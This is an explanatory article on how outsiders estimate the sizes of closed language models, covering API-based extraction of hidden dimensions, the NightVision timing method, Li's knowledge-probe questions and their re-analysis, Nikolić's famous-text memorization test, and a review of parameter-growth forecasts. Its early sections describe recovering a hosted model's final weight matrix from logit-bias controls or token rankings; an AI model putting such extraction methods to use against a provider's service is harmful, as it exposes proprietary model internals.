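The interfaces for the newest leading models return less information. According to an error message that a customer quotes in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* on Google's developer forum, two Gemini 3 models don't return probabilities. According to a similar message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models don't return them either, though one customer still got some from GPT-5.1. These are individual reports, and companies can change their settings at any time.

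Hiding the probabilities may not be enough if customers can still adjust the scores. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that the documentation of several hosted interfaces still includes such controls. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the last matrix of a small model, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity, using only the tokens the model chose. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, recovered an approximate last matrix from complete rankings of tokens, without any probabilities. Neither result has produced a new size estimate for a leading closed model.

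### NightVision

In July 2026 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center presented NightVision, a method for interfaces that return only the probability of the token the model picks. The researchers send each prompt many times, so that the model picks different tokens and the interface returns the probability of each. Once many tokens have appeared under most of the prompts, their probabilities form a table without gaps, and the researchers estimate the number of independent directions in it.

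NightVision also estimates depth, meaning the number of layers, from the time a model takes to start answering. For very long prompts, most of that time goes into attention, so roughly:

time ≈ constant × layers × hidden dimension × prompt length² + fixed delay

The researchers find the constant by timing models whose architecture they know. They then use the equation and their estimate of the hidden dimension to calculate the number of layers, and a formula for a typical transformer to calculate the parameter count.

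Their 32 test models included no closed ones, and the largest were two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, with four exactly right and another eight within 10%. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were about 53%, but these figures assume that the true hidden dimension is known, and an outsider would have to estimate it. When the researchers estimated it for their larger models, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. Below 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%.

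The method has most trouble with wide models. The table must include more tokens than the hidden dimension, so a wider model needs more requests. Even with up to a million repetitions of each of 20,000 prompts, about 800 billion tokens per model, the method greatly underestimated the hidden dimension of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 4,096. No model tested was wider, and GPT-3 is three times as wide. At $8 per million input tokens, the current price of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 800 billion tokens would cost $6.4 million. To get within 30% of the true hidden dimension, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method.

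The method estimates the hidden dimension most accurately for mixture-of-experts models, with an average error of 9%, but their parameter counts are harder to estimate. The formula assumes a dense model unless the researchers supply the proportions of the real architecture. They did this for models whose proportions they could look up, which isn't possible for closed models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the default proportions give 3.2 billion parameters even with the correct hidden dimension, depth and vocabulary. That is close to the 3.4 billion it uses on each token but only about a tenth of the 30.5 billion it stores.

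Timing a commercial service would add more errors. The researchers timed one request at a time, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on mixture-of-experts services or in varied serving conditions. When they calibrated it on one type of Nvidia chip and applied it to another, the average error stayed around 50%, but they had several models running on both chips for comparison. The Qwen3.5 models needed a separate calibration because many of their layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, and an outsider wouldn't know whether a closed model does the same. The probabilities also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and got slightly different values each time.

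## Estimating size from what a model has memorized

A model's hidden dimension is a poor guide to how many experts it stores, and its speed and price depend on hardware that outsiders can't see. Researchers can also estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. Nobody can work out from general principles that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so a model that gives the right year without looking it up must have stored it in its parameters. The more such facts a model can recall, the more parameters it should have.

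### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Nearly all the details were random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained. (One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds.) Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

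*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization with random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off. The average limit was 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for 32-bit ones, and people usually quote 3.6. The models behind these averages had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a trillion-parameter model is a long extrapolation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) used a different measure, the smallest hidden dimension with which a transformer can memorize a dataset perfectly. That dimension grew only logarithmically with the size of the dataset over the range tested, which is a reason to treat any fixed number of bits per parameter as a rule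 of thumb.

These capacities imply a minimum size for a model, but a very low one. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or 4.5 parameters at 2 bits each. A model that answered 1,400 such questions correctly would need at least 6,300 parameters to store the answers. Even a complete inventory of a model's knowledge might not reveal much about its size. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters.

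To estimate size in practice, researchers must therefore also assume that models of the same size learn about the same amount from the web. Some facts appear on millions of web pages and others on only a few, and larger models recall rarer facts. Researchers can test open-weight models of known size to see how rare a fact each can recall, then give a closed model the same test and estimate its size by comparison. The estimate can be too high as well as too low.

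The biography experiments show how inaccurate the comparison could be. With 100 exposures to each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training text was junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A developer with cleaner or better-labelled data could therefore get much more knowledge into a model of the same size.

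The same experiments support estimating a model's total parameters from its knowledge. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than a dense model, although it used 8.8% of its parameters on each token.

### Why ordinary benchmarks no longer work

Benchmark scores once gave good size estimates. In 2021 OpenAI sold access to four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes. Leo Gao of EleutherAI ran them on several tests from the GPT-3 paper, which gives scores for eight models of known size, and looked for the closest matches. These are the results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage:

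| Model sold by OpenAI | Score | Closest model in the GPT-3 paper | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% |

Gao called the match suggestive but not ironclad. It held up well for Ada and Babbage. Carlini and colleagues later found that each has the same hidden dimension as the GPT-3 model Gao had matched it with.

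The method worked because OpenAI had trained the models in the GPT-3 paper in much the same way, so they differed mainly in size. Models from different companies and years also differ in how well their developers trained them. To measure how much this matters, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI (not the Li of the biography experiments) collected published scores for open-weight models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). He estimated how fast scores rise each month among models of the same size.

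| Test | Models | R² between score and size | Rise per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.8 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| Li's own factual questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |

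For models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rise by 2 points a month, so a new model scores 24 points higher than a year-old one. Someone who estimated size from that score would mistake better training for more parameters. Scores on factual questions hardly change over time at a given size, though only ten models had published SimpleQA results.

### Li's 1,400 questions

Li's method, published in April 2026, uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from questions almost every model answers correctly to questions almost none does. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the third includes the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the seventh includes the country where a mountain called Tadekho Hill is located (Canada).

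Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing ability as landmarks. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret, and included Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which is usually a sign that a question is ambiguous.

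He took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-5 write 401 more. GPT-5 could write few hard ones because it can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. In the first version of the paper, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail earned half a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across the seven tiers to get what he called accuracy. He plotted it against size for 89 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

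accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(size in billions) + 0.132

Turning the formula round gives the size of a closed model:

log₁₀(size in billions) = (accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 71.9%, so the right-hand side is 0.587 / 0.147, or 3.99. This gives an estimate of 10^3.99 billion parameters, or about 9.8 trillion. Li used unrounded constants and got 9.7 trillion, which is the estimate Thompson quotes.

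Because size is on a logarithmic scale, small changes in accuracy have large effects on the size estimate. Five more points, equivalent to 70 of the 1,400 questions, multiply the estimate by 10^(0.05/0.147), or 2.2. Under this scoring, a model could gain those points without knowing any more facts, by refusing 70 questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

Li checked the line by leaving out one open-weight model at a time and predicting its size from the others. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.6 of the true size, and 88% were within a factor of 3. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 51%.

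### The re-analysis

Two outside researchers soon re-ran Li's published code and found two problems that greatly changed the results.

The first was in the scoring. According to the paper, a tier's score could fall below zero if a model gave many wrong answers, but the code replaced every negative score with zero. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this floor raised their scores most and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead in accuracy implies a larger lead in size. In Li's own later comparison, ten extra points of accuracy imply a model 4.0 times as large with the floor and 2.2 times as large without it.

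The second problem was flawed questions. The researchers flagged 131, or 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Questions about computer scientists were the worst group, and a quarter of them used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each.

Removing the flagged questions and the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5 fell from 4.1 to 1.3 trillion, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 1.1 trillion. The two researchers offered the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, not as a good estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

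Their corrections also made the line fit the open-weight models less well. R² fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3 in either direction to nearly 6. This worse fit is the best argument for keeping the floor, since no scoring rule is correct in itself and the one with the floor predicted known sizes better. But a rule that works well up to 1.6 trillion parameters may fail for larger models, and GPT-5.5 is probably larger than that.

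Li accepted the criticism. He had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them. He then published estimates for every combination of three choices: the penalty for a wrong answer, the floor, and whether to fit the line to all open-weight models or only to mixtures of experts. These are his figures for GPT-5.5:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Line fitted to all open models | Line fitted to mixtures of experts |
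|---|---|---|---|
| None | makes no difference | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| 0.5 points | yes | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| 0.5 points | no | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 1 point | yes | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| 1 point | no | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

(The original 9.7 trillion came from GPT-5.5 with reasoning mode on, which scored slightly higher.) The estimates run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, all for the same model and from the same answers. Li concluded that he should have reported a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

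Factual recall at a given size has not improved over time, a finding that held in all the tests. Li had fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 96 open-weight models from September 2023 to April 2026. If models had gained knowledge per parameter as quickly as some researchers say they gain reasoning ability, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.2 points a month. It changed by −0.1 points a month, with a 95% range of −0.3 to +0.1. The re-analysis gave much the same result after allowing for differences between developers, with or without the floor.

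Total parameters still did better than active parameters, but their advantage was smaller. Active counts in Li's sample mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² even when predictions are good. Active parameters did only about 13% worse on prediction error.

### The revised estimates

In July 2026 Li published a revision that drops the penalty, so refusals and wrong answers both score zero. No score can be negative, so the floor no longer matters. A penalty of a quarter of a point would have fitted the open-weight models slightly better, but he preferred a rule that nobody could adjust to get the answer they wanted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a page about the question set, also counts refusals as wrong.

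Li also cleaned up the questions and fitted the line to 93 models, which gave an R² of 0.91. The 90% prediction interval, the range expected to contain nine out of ten new models, extends a factor of 3.2 either way. The new formula is:

log₁₀(size in billions) = (accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159

The revised paper is inconsistent, because its abstract and main table still give the first version's results, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The estimates in the last column below come from applying the new formula to the new scores. As in the first version, they use the higher of each model's scores with and without reasoning.

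| Model | First version | Revised scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion | 390 billion |
| GPT-4 | 666 billion | 620 billion |

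The two versions differ even in which models they rank as larger. The first version estimated Claude Opus 4.7 at more than three times the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the revision estimates it at about a quarter of the size. Claude models refuse more often when unsure, so their estimates fell most when the revision stopped scoring refusals above wrong answers.

GPT-4 is the best available test on a closed model, since there is a fairly credible leak to compare the estimate with. The revised estimate is about a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 190 billion to 2.0 trillion. The leaked figure falls just inside that range, so the estimate is consistent with the leak but supports it only weakly. For GPT-4o, the revised estimate is about twice the 200 billion that Erdil inferred from speed and price, a difference well within the error of both methods.

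The threefold interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It describes the scatter of open-weight models around one line, with one scoring rule and one set of questions. Without a penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters in Li's reply and 4.7 trillion after he cleaned the questions and updated the set of models. He also left models out of the calibration if they refused to answer too often or if later training had damaged their recall. That makes sense for finding the trend, but an outsider can't tell whether a closed model has either problem.

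### Completing famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on 37 famous texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. He gives a model a fragment of a text and asks for the next word, rather than asking it questions. Larger models get more of the words right.

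For each text he took 100 random fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. He gave the model each fragment with five differently worded instructions, and counted the answer as correct if any of the five produced the right word. To separate memory of the famous texts from general skill at guessing words, he ran the same test on four obscure recent texts and subtracted the results. Each model therefore has a raw and an adjusted score for each of 37 texts at each of six lengths, or 444 numbers in total. The procedure takes 123,000 requests but only a few million tokens of input, whereas NightVision needed about 800 billion.

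Nikolić then reduced the 444 numbers to a single score, z, using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, z followed size closely:

size in billions ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. All 19 predictions were within a factor of two. They were more accurate than those from Li's method, but they covered a smaller and more uniform group of models. Nikolić included only general-purpose models with at least 8 billion parameters that could answer without reasoning first.

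He also built a test to determine which of two models is larger. It averages the difference in their accuracy on each text, then checks whether one model scores higher on more texts, and by larger margins, than chance would explain. Each text counts as one observation because scores on different fragments of the same book tend to rise and fall together. Among the 19 dense models, when the test identified one model as larger, it was correct about 91% of the time.

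#### Lower bounds for mixtures of experts

The formula is unreliable for mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić argues that such a model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so it shouldn't predict famous texts better than a dense model with the same total. He therefore reports a lower bound on the total, which is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the mixture clearly outperforms, whichever is higher.

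For 16 open-weight mixtures of experts, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the stated size. The bound for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, was 405 billion. For MiMo-V2-Pro, which Nikolić also lists at a trillion, it was only 111 billion. Because the range is so wide, multiplying a bound by a typical factor wouldn't recover the true size.

Nikolić reports that all 16 bounds were valid, but the 86% result, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, probably isn't. He lists that model at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion. But WizardLM-2 is a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion because its experts share some of their parameters. The bound for WizardLM-2 was 151 billion, about 7% above Li's figure. If Li's figure is right, the method failed once in 16 cases, by a small margin, and the highest valid result is 60%, for DeepSeek V3.1.

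#### Bounds for closed models

Nikolić treats every closed model as a possible mixture of experts. The table compares his bounds with the results of Li's revised method. It uses Li's scores for models with reasoning turned off, because Nikolić also turned it off. The middle column is the formula's estimate before halving.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's formula | Li's revised formula |
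|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 572 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 99 billion | 28 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 139 billion | 390 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 billion | 17 billion | 245 billion |

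Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o is compatible with both Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and Li's of 390 billion. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 conflict, because Nikolić's lower bound is eight times Li's estimate and well above the top of its 90% range. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 does not strictly contradict Nikolić's bound, but it is 20 times as large, a wider gap than for any open-weight model Nikolić tested.

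Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension is no more than about 4,650, which provides a check on estimates of its size. A dense model with a hidden dimension that small could have 17 billion parameters, but it would need implausibly many layers to reach Li's estimate of 245 billion. Li's estimate could be right only if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture of experts.

Two models with the same lower bound can differ greatly in size, so Nikolić's bounds don't support his inference that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. He takes it as a sign of this that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound, 111 billion parameters. That figure is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that either of them clearly beat. Claude Sonnet 4's bound of 405 billion is likewise the size of the largest dense model in the comparison.

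The method also assumes that all developers trained on the famous texts to a similar extent. Nikolić supports this by showing that models agree closely on which famous texts are easiest to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This suggests that *Hamlet* is more common than *The Moonstone* in everyone's training data, but not that everyone repeated *Hamlet* equally often, because a developer could double the exposure to every book without changing the ranking.

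### Refusals and guesses

Refusing questions that a model could have answered lowers its score, and so lowers the estimate of its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's revised test and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The formula converts these scores to estimates of 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have made its new model 22 times smaller. The older model refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier and the newer one refused 85%, which explains most of the difference.

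Even a change of settings can greatly alter the estimate. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score drops to 61.6%, which lowers its estimated size from 1.1 trillion parameters to 225 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, is estimated at 2.2 trillion with reasoning and 181 billion without. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so at least one of its two estimates must be badly wrong.

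Li says that estimates for models that often refuse are best read as lower bounds. Nikolić's method is less affected by refusals because few models refuse to continue a line of Shakespeare. It would still underestimate the size of a model trained not to recite books, or one that had forgotten literature during heavy training on code.

Guessing has the opposite effect, because a model that always answers will sometimes be right by luck, and wrong answers carry no penalty. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, got 18% in Li's seventh tier, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20%. A model that small can't plausibly know so many of the most obscure facts in the test. Lucky guesses, half marks for naming a common research field and mistakes by the grading model could all have raised its score. The formula gives SmolLM2-360M about 2 billion parameters, roughly five times its actual size.

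### Distillation

Distillation could make a small model seem larger than it is, because a larger model's output might state rare facts more often and more clearly than the web does. The small model can't exceed its storage capacity, but most models probably store far fewer facts than they could. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ten times as many exposures to each fact doubled the knowledge stored per parameter, and an increase like that could make a model look larger in Li's test.

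There is little direct evidence. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Li's formula gives an estimate of 119 billion parameters for the distilled model, compared with 113 billion for Llama 3.3 70B, so the distillation barely raised the estimate. However, this distillation was fairly brief further training on R1's worked solutions, which contain few obscure facts, so it is weak evidence about models that learn from a larger one throughout their training.

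DeepSeek V4 Flash is a more worrying case because it has 284 billion parameters, but the formula gives 1.5 trillion. Distillation from a larger model or unusually good training data might explain the gap. The formula could also overestimate a closed model's size fivefold. This risk matters most for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil suspected were distilled.

### Beyond the largest open model

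Li's highest estimates come from extending the line beyond the models used to fit it. The largest open-weight model he used had 1.6 trillion parameters, and few others reached a trillion. He warns that estimates above that level are less certain than the threefold interval suggests.

The test also has few questions hard enough to separate the leading models clearly. GPT-5.5 answers at least 95% correctly in each of the first five tiers, which leaves only the 400 questions in the last two. The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right, which gives an advantage to models with similar training data. For this reason, Li excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro and the related Gemini 3 Flash models from his main estimates.

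It isn't clear which way the line bends at larger sizes. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must level off eventually, and a straight line would then underestimate the largest models. But if the companies with the largest budgets also have the cleanest text, that better data would make the line overestimate their models. Fitting the line only to mixtures of experts, which most leading closed models probably are, raises the revised estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters.

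Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are both well above the old limit, so running Li's questions on them would better test whether the line still holds at sizes up to K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. That range includes most of his revised estimates, but not the one for GPT-5.5. Nobody seems to have published the result by early December 2026.

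## Forecasts made from parameter growth and how they fared

In the years after GPT-3, many forecasters treated parameter counts as a measure of AI progress. They had a reason to, because Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws related a model's size to how well it predicts text. Villalobos and colleagues likewise studied model sizes because they expected trends in size to help explain trends in performance.

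Others compared parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons in the brain. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, and a common type of neuron in the cortex at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. If all neurons had that many, the brain would have 86 to 860 trillion synapses. The essay gives more weight to the low end because other types of neuron probably have fewer synapses.

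In April 2021, Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected "multi-trillion parameter models by next year", according to AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Live Blog* (2021). A slide from the keynote (NVIDIA, 2021) plots language models from 94 million parameters up to GPT-3 and projects models with 100 trillion by 2023. Future Timeline (2021) offered a "loose comparison" between that figure and the brain's roughly 125 trillion synapses.

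Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T fulfilled the first prediction within months, though it was mainly a demonstration. The second prediction was far off, since GPT-4's reported size is less than a fiftieth of 100 trillion. Yet Huang was assuming that growth would slow. Reaching 100 trillion parameters by mid-2023 required growth of about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-3, whereas the largest dense models had grown by 1.6 a year between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

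### Parameter counts in the biological anchors report

The best-known forecast to use parameter counts relied on them much less. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", one with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and when a developer could afford it. She derived a parameter count from an estimate of the brain's computing speed, rather than from the growth in model sizes, and used it to work out how much training data the model would need.

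Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, or 10¹⁶ per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second.

To convert computing speed into a parameter count, she noted that typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. A model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, and so perform 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Dividing 10¹⁶ operations per second by this range gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

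The parameter count then enters the formula for training compute:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second and P is the parameter count. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, where K and α are based on theory and earlier experiments. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds the model must run before its performance can be judged. It might be one second for predicting a word, but years for a skill whose results take years to appear. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

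She combined this approach with others, each anchored to a different biological quantity. The weights come from Epoch AI's summary of her framework:

| Anchor | Weight | Parameter count | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with short, medium or long horizons | 65% | about 300 trillion | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | 10% | about 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ |
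| Evolution | 10% | not used | 10⁴¹ |
| Lifetime | 5% | not used | 10²⁸ |

The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Parameter counts therefore affect anchors with 75% of the weight, but only through the amount of training data.

The genome anchor shows that a parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. It assumes 400,000 times fewer parameters than the neural network anchors, yet its median compute estimate is higher than that of the short-horizon neural network anchor. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a compact model, since it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter at each step. Developers have since moved towards models that perform fewer operations per parameter. Kimi K3 leaves most of its parameters unused for each token, so it performs only about 0.07 operations per stored parameter, well below Cotra's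 range of 1 to 100. She had mentioned GShard as a design of this kind, but based her estimate on more typical networks.

Ajeya Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates are about 200%. Combined with faster growth in compute, this made the total improvement 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Putting the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model moves its median from 2043 to 2030.

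The retrospective does not identify her parameter estimate as a source of error, and nobody can check that estimate until someone builds a transformative model. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is about a hundredth of her central figure and below the low end of her range. If a model of that size proved transformative, her estimate would have been much too high.

### Extending the trend line to 2026

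The regression on notable models from 2018 to 2022 is easier to test. Its line starts near 30 million parameters in mid-2018 and rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. Over eight and a half years that makes 7.65 orders, so at the end of 2026 the line reaches:

3 × 10⁷ × 10^7.65 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ parameters

That is 1,300 trillion. The largest current model with a disclosed size is Kimi K3, which Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) also lists at 2.8 trillion. Two gentler trends come closer:

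| Trend, extended to the end of 2026 | Predicted size | Relative to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 0.9 orders of magnitude a year | 1,300 trillion | 480 times as large |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, tenfold every 33 months | 43 trillion | 15 times as large |
| Models below the parameter gap, 0.5 orders a year | 0.5 trillion | a fifth of the size |

Undisclosed models are very unlikely to be large enough to close the gap. Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 was among the highest for any closed model. Thompson puts the top of that estimate's 90% range at 28.7 trillion parameters, and the line is still 47 times higher. Uncertainty about the slope can't explain the miss either, because even the slowest growth in the regression's range, a doubling every 4.3 months, gives about 400 trillion parameters.

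The trend line's forecasts became too high soon after the data ended. The line passed GPT-4's reported size in late 2023 and Kimi K3's around the start of 2024, two and a half years before K3 came out. Because the line runs through the middle of the data, the largest models should have stayed well above it.

Erdil had already written in December 2024 that if parameter counts had kept growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, models would by then have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimated that the leading models had instead shrunk.

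Dense models could not have kept to the line, because their training compute would have had to grow much too fast. Increasing parameter counts by 0.9 orders of magnitude, or nearly eightfold, every year would have required about 17 times as much compute each year under Kaplan's rule and about 63 times as much under Chinchilla's. The largest language models' compute was growing only about fivefold a year. By Chinchilla's rule, a dense model with 1,300 trillion parameters would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP to train, ten million times as much as GPT-4 reportedly took.

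The slope of 0.5 gave the closest forecast, about 530 billion parameters. That is not far from the totals of two 2026 models, A.X K2 (688 billion) and GLM-5.4 (750 billion), which supports Villalobos and colleagues' view that the data after 2018 contained two trends. The match is only rough, though, because the trend came mostly from dense models and the 2026 totals are for mixture-of-experts models.

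### Scoring the stated predictions

Villalobos and colleagues also made predictions in 2022 that went beyond the trend line, and Erdil attached probabilities to two of his.

| Prediction | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other models will catch up with the flat group of very large ones | Villalobos and colleagues | Mostly right for total parameters |
| Dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters will meet hardware limits | Villalobos and colleagues | Untested |
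| After a big jump in size, smaller models will stop competing on the same tasks | Villalobos and colleagues | Wrong for GPT-4 |
| Most next-generation models will have more parameters than GPT-4 (80%) | Erdil | Due, but impossible to score |
| Sizes will then grow less than tenfold in three years (60%) | Erdil | Not due until about 2028 |

#### The 2022 paper

Models with at least 70 billion total parameters, the flat group's range, have become common since 2022. Shepparton News reports that two Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters before Kimi K3 came out, and that several other Chinese developers had passed a trillion. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model*, Nvidia is also planning a model of that size, to follow one with 550 billion parameters. Developers mostly reached these totals with mixtures of experts. The largest models got smaller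 when measured by active parameters. Scoring the forecast properly would require a new regression on notable models, which nobody seems to have published.

The hardware prediction started from Nvidia's test of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Summit, one of the largest supercomputers of the time, had 27,648, nine times as many. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably need a larger supercomputer, several linked supercomputers, or memory outside the GPUs.

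No developer is known to have trained a dense model close to that size, so the prediction remains open. But the reasoning behind it was weak. Nvidia had used 3,072 chips for speed, and its model would have fit on fewer. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes 160 terabytes, which would fit on 2,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, though intermediate results would need more memory. Compute was a tighter limit, since training the model by Chinchilla's rule would take about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 500 times the figure reported for GPT-4.

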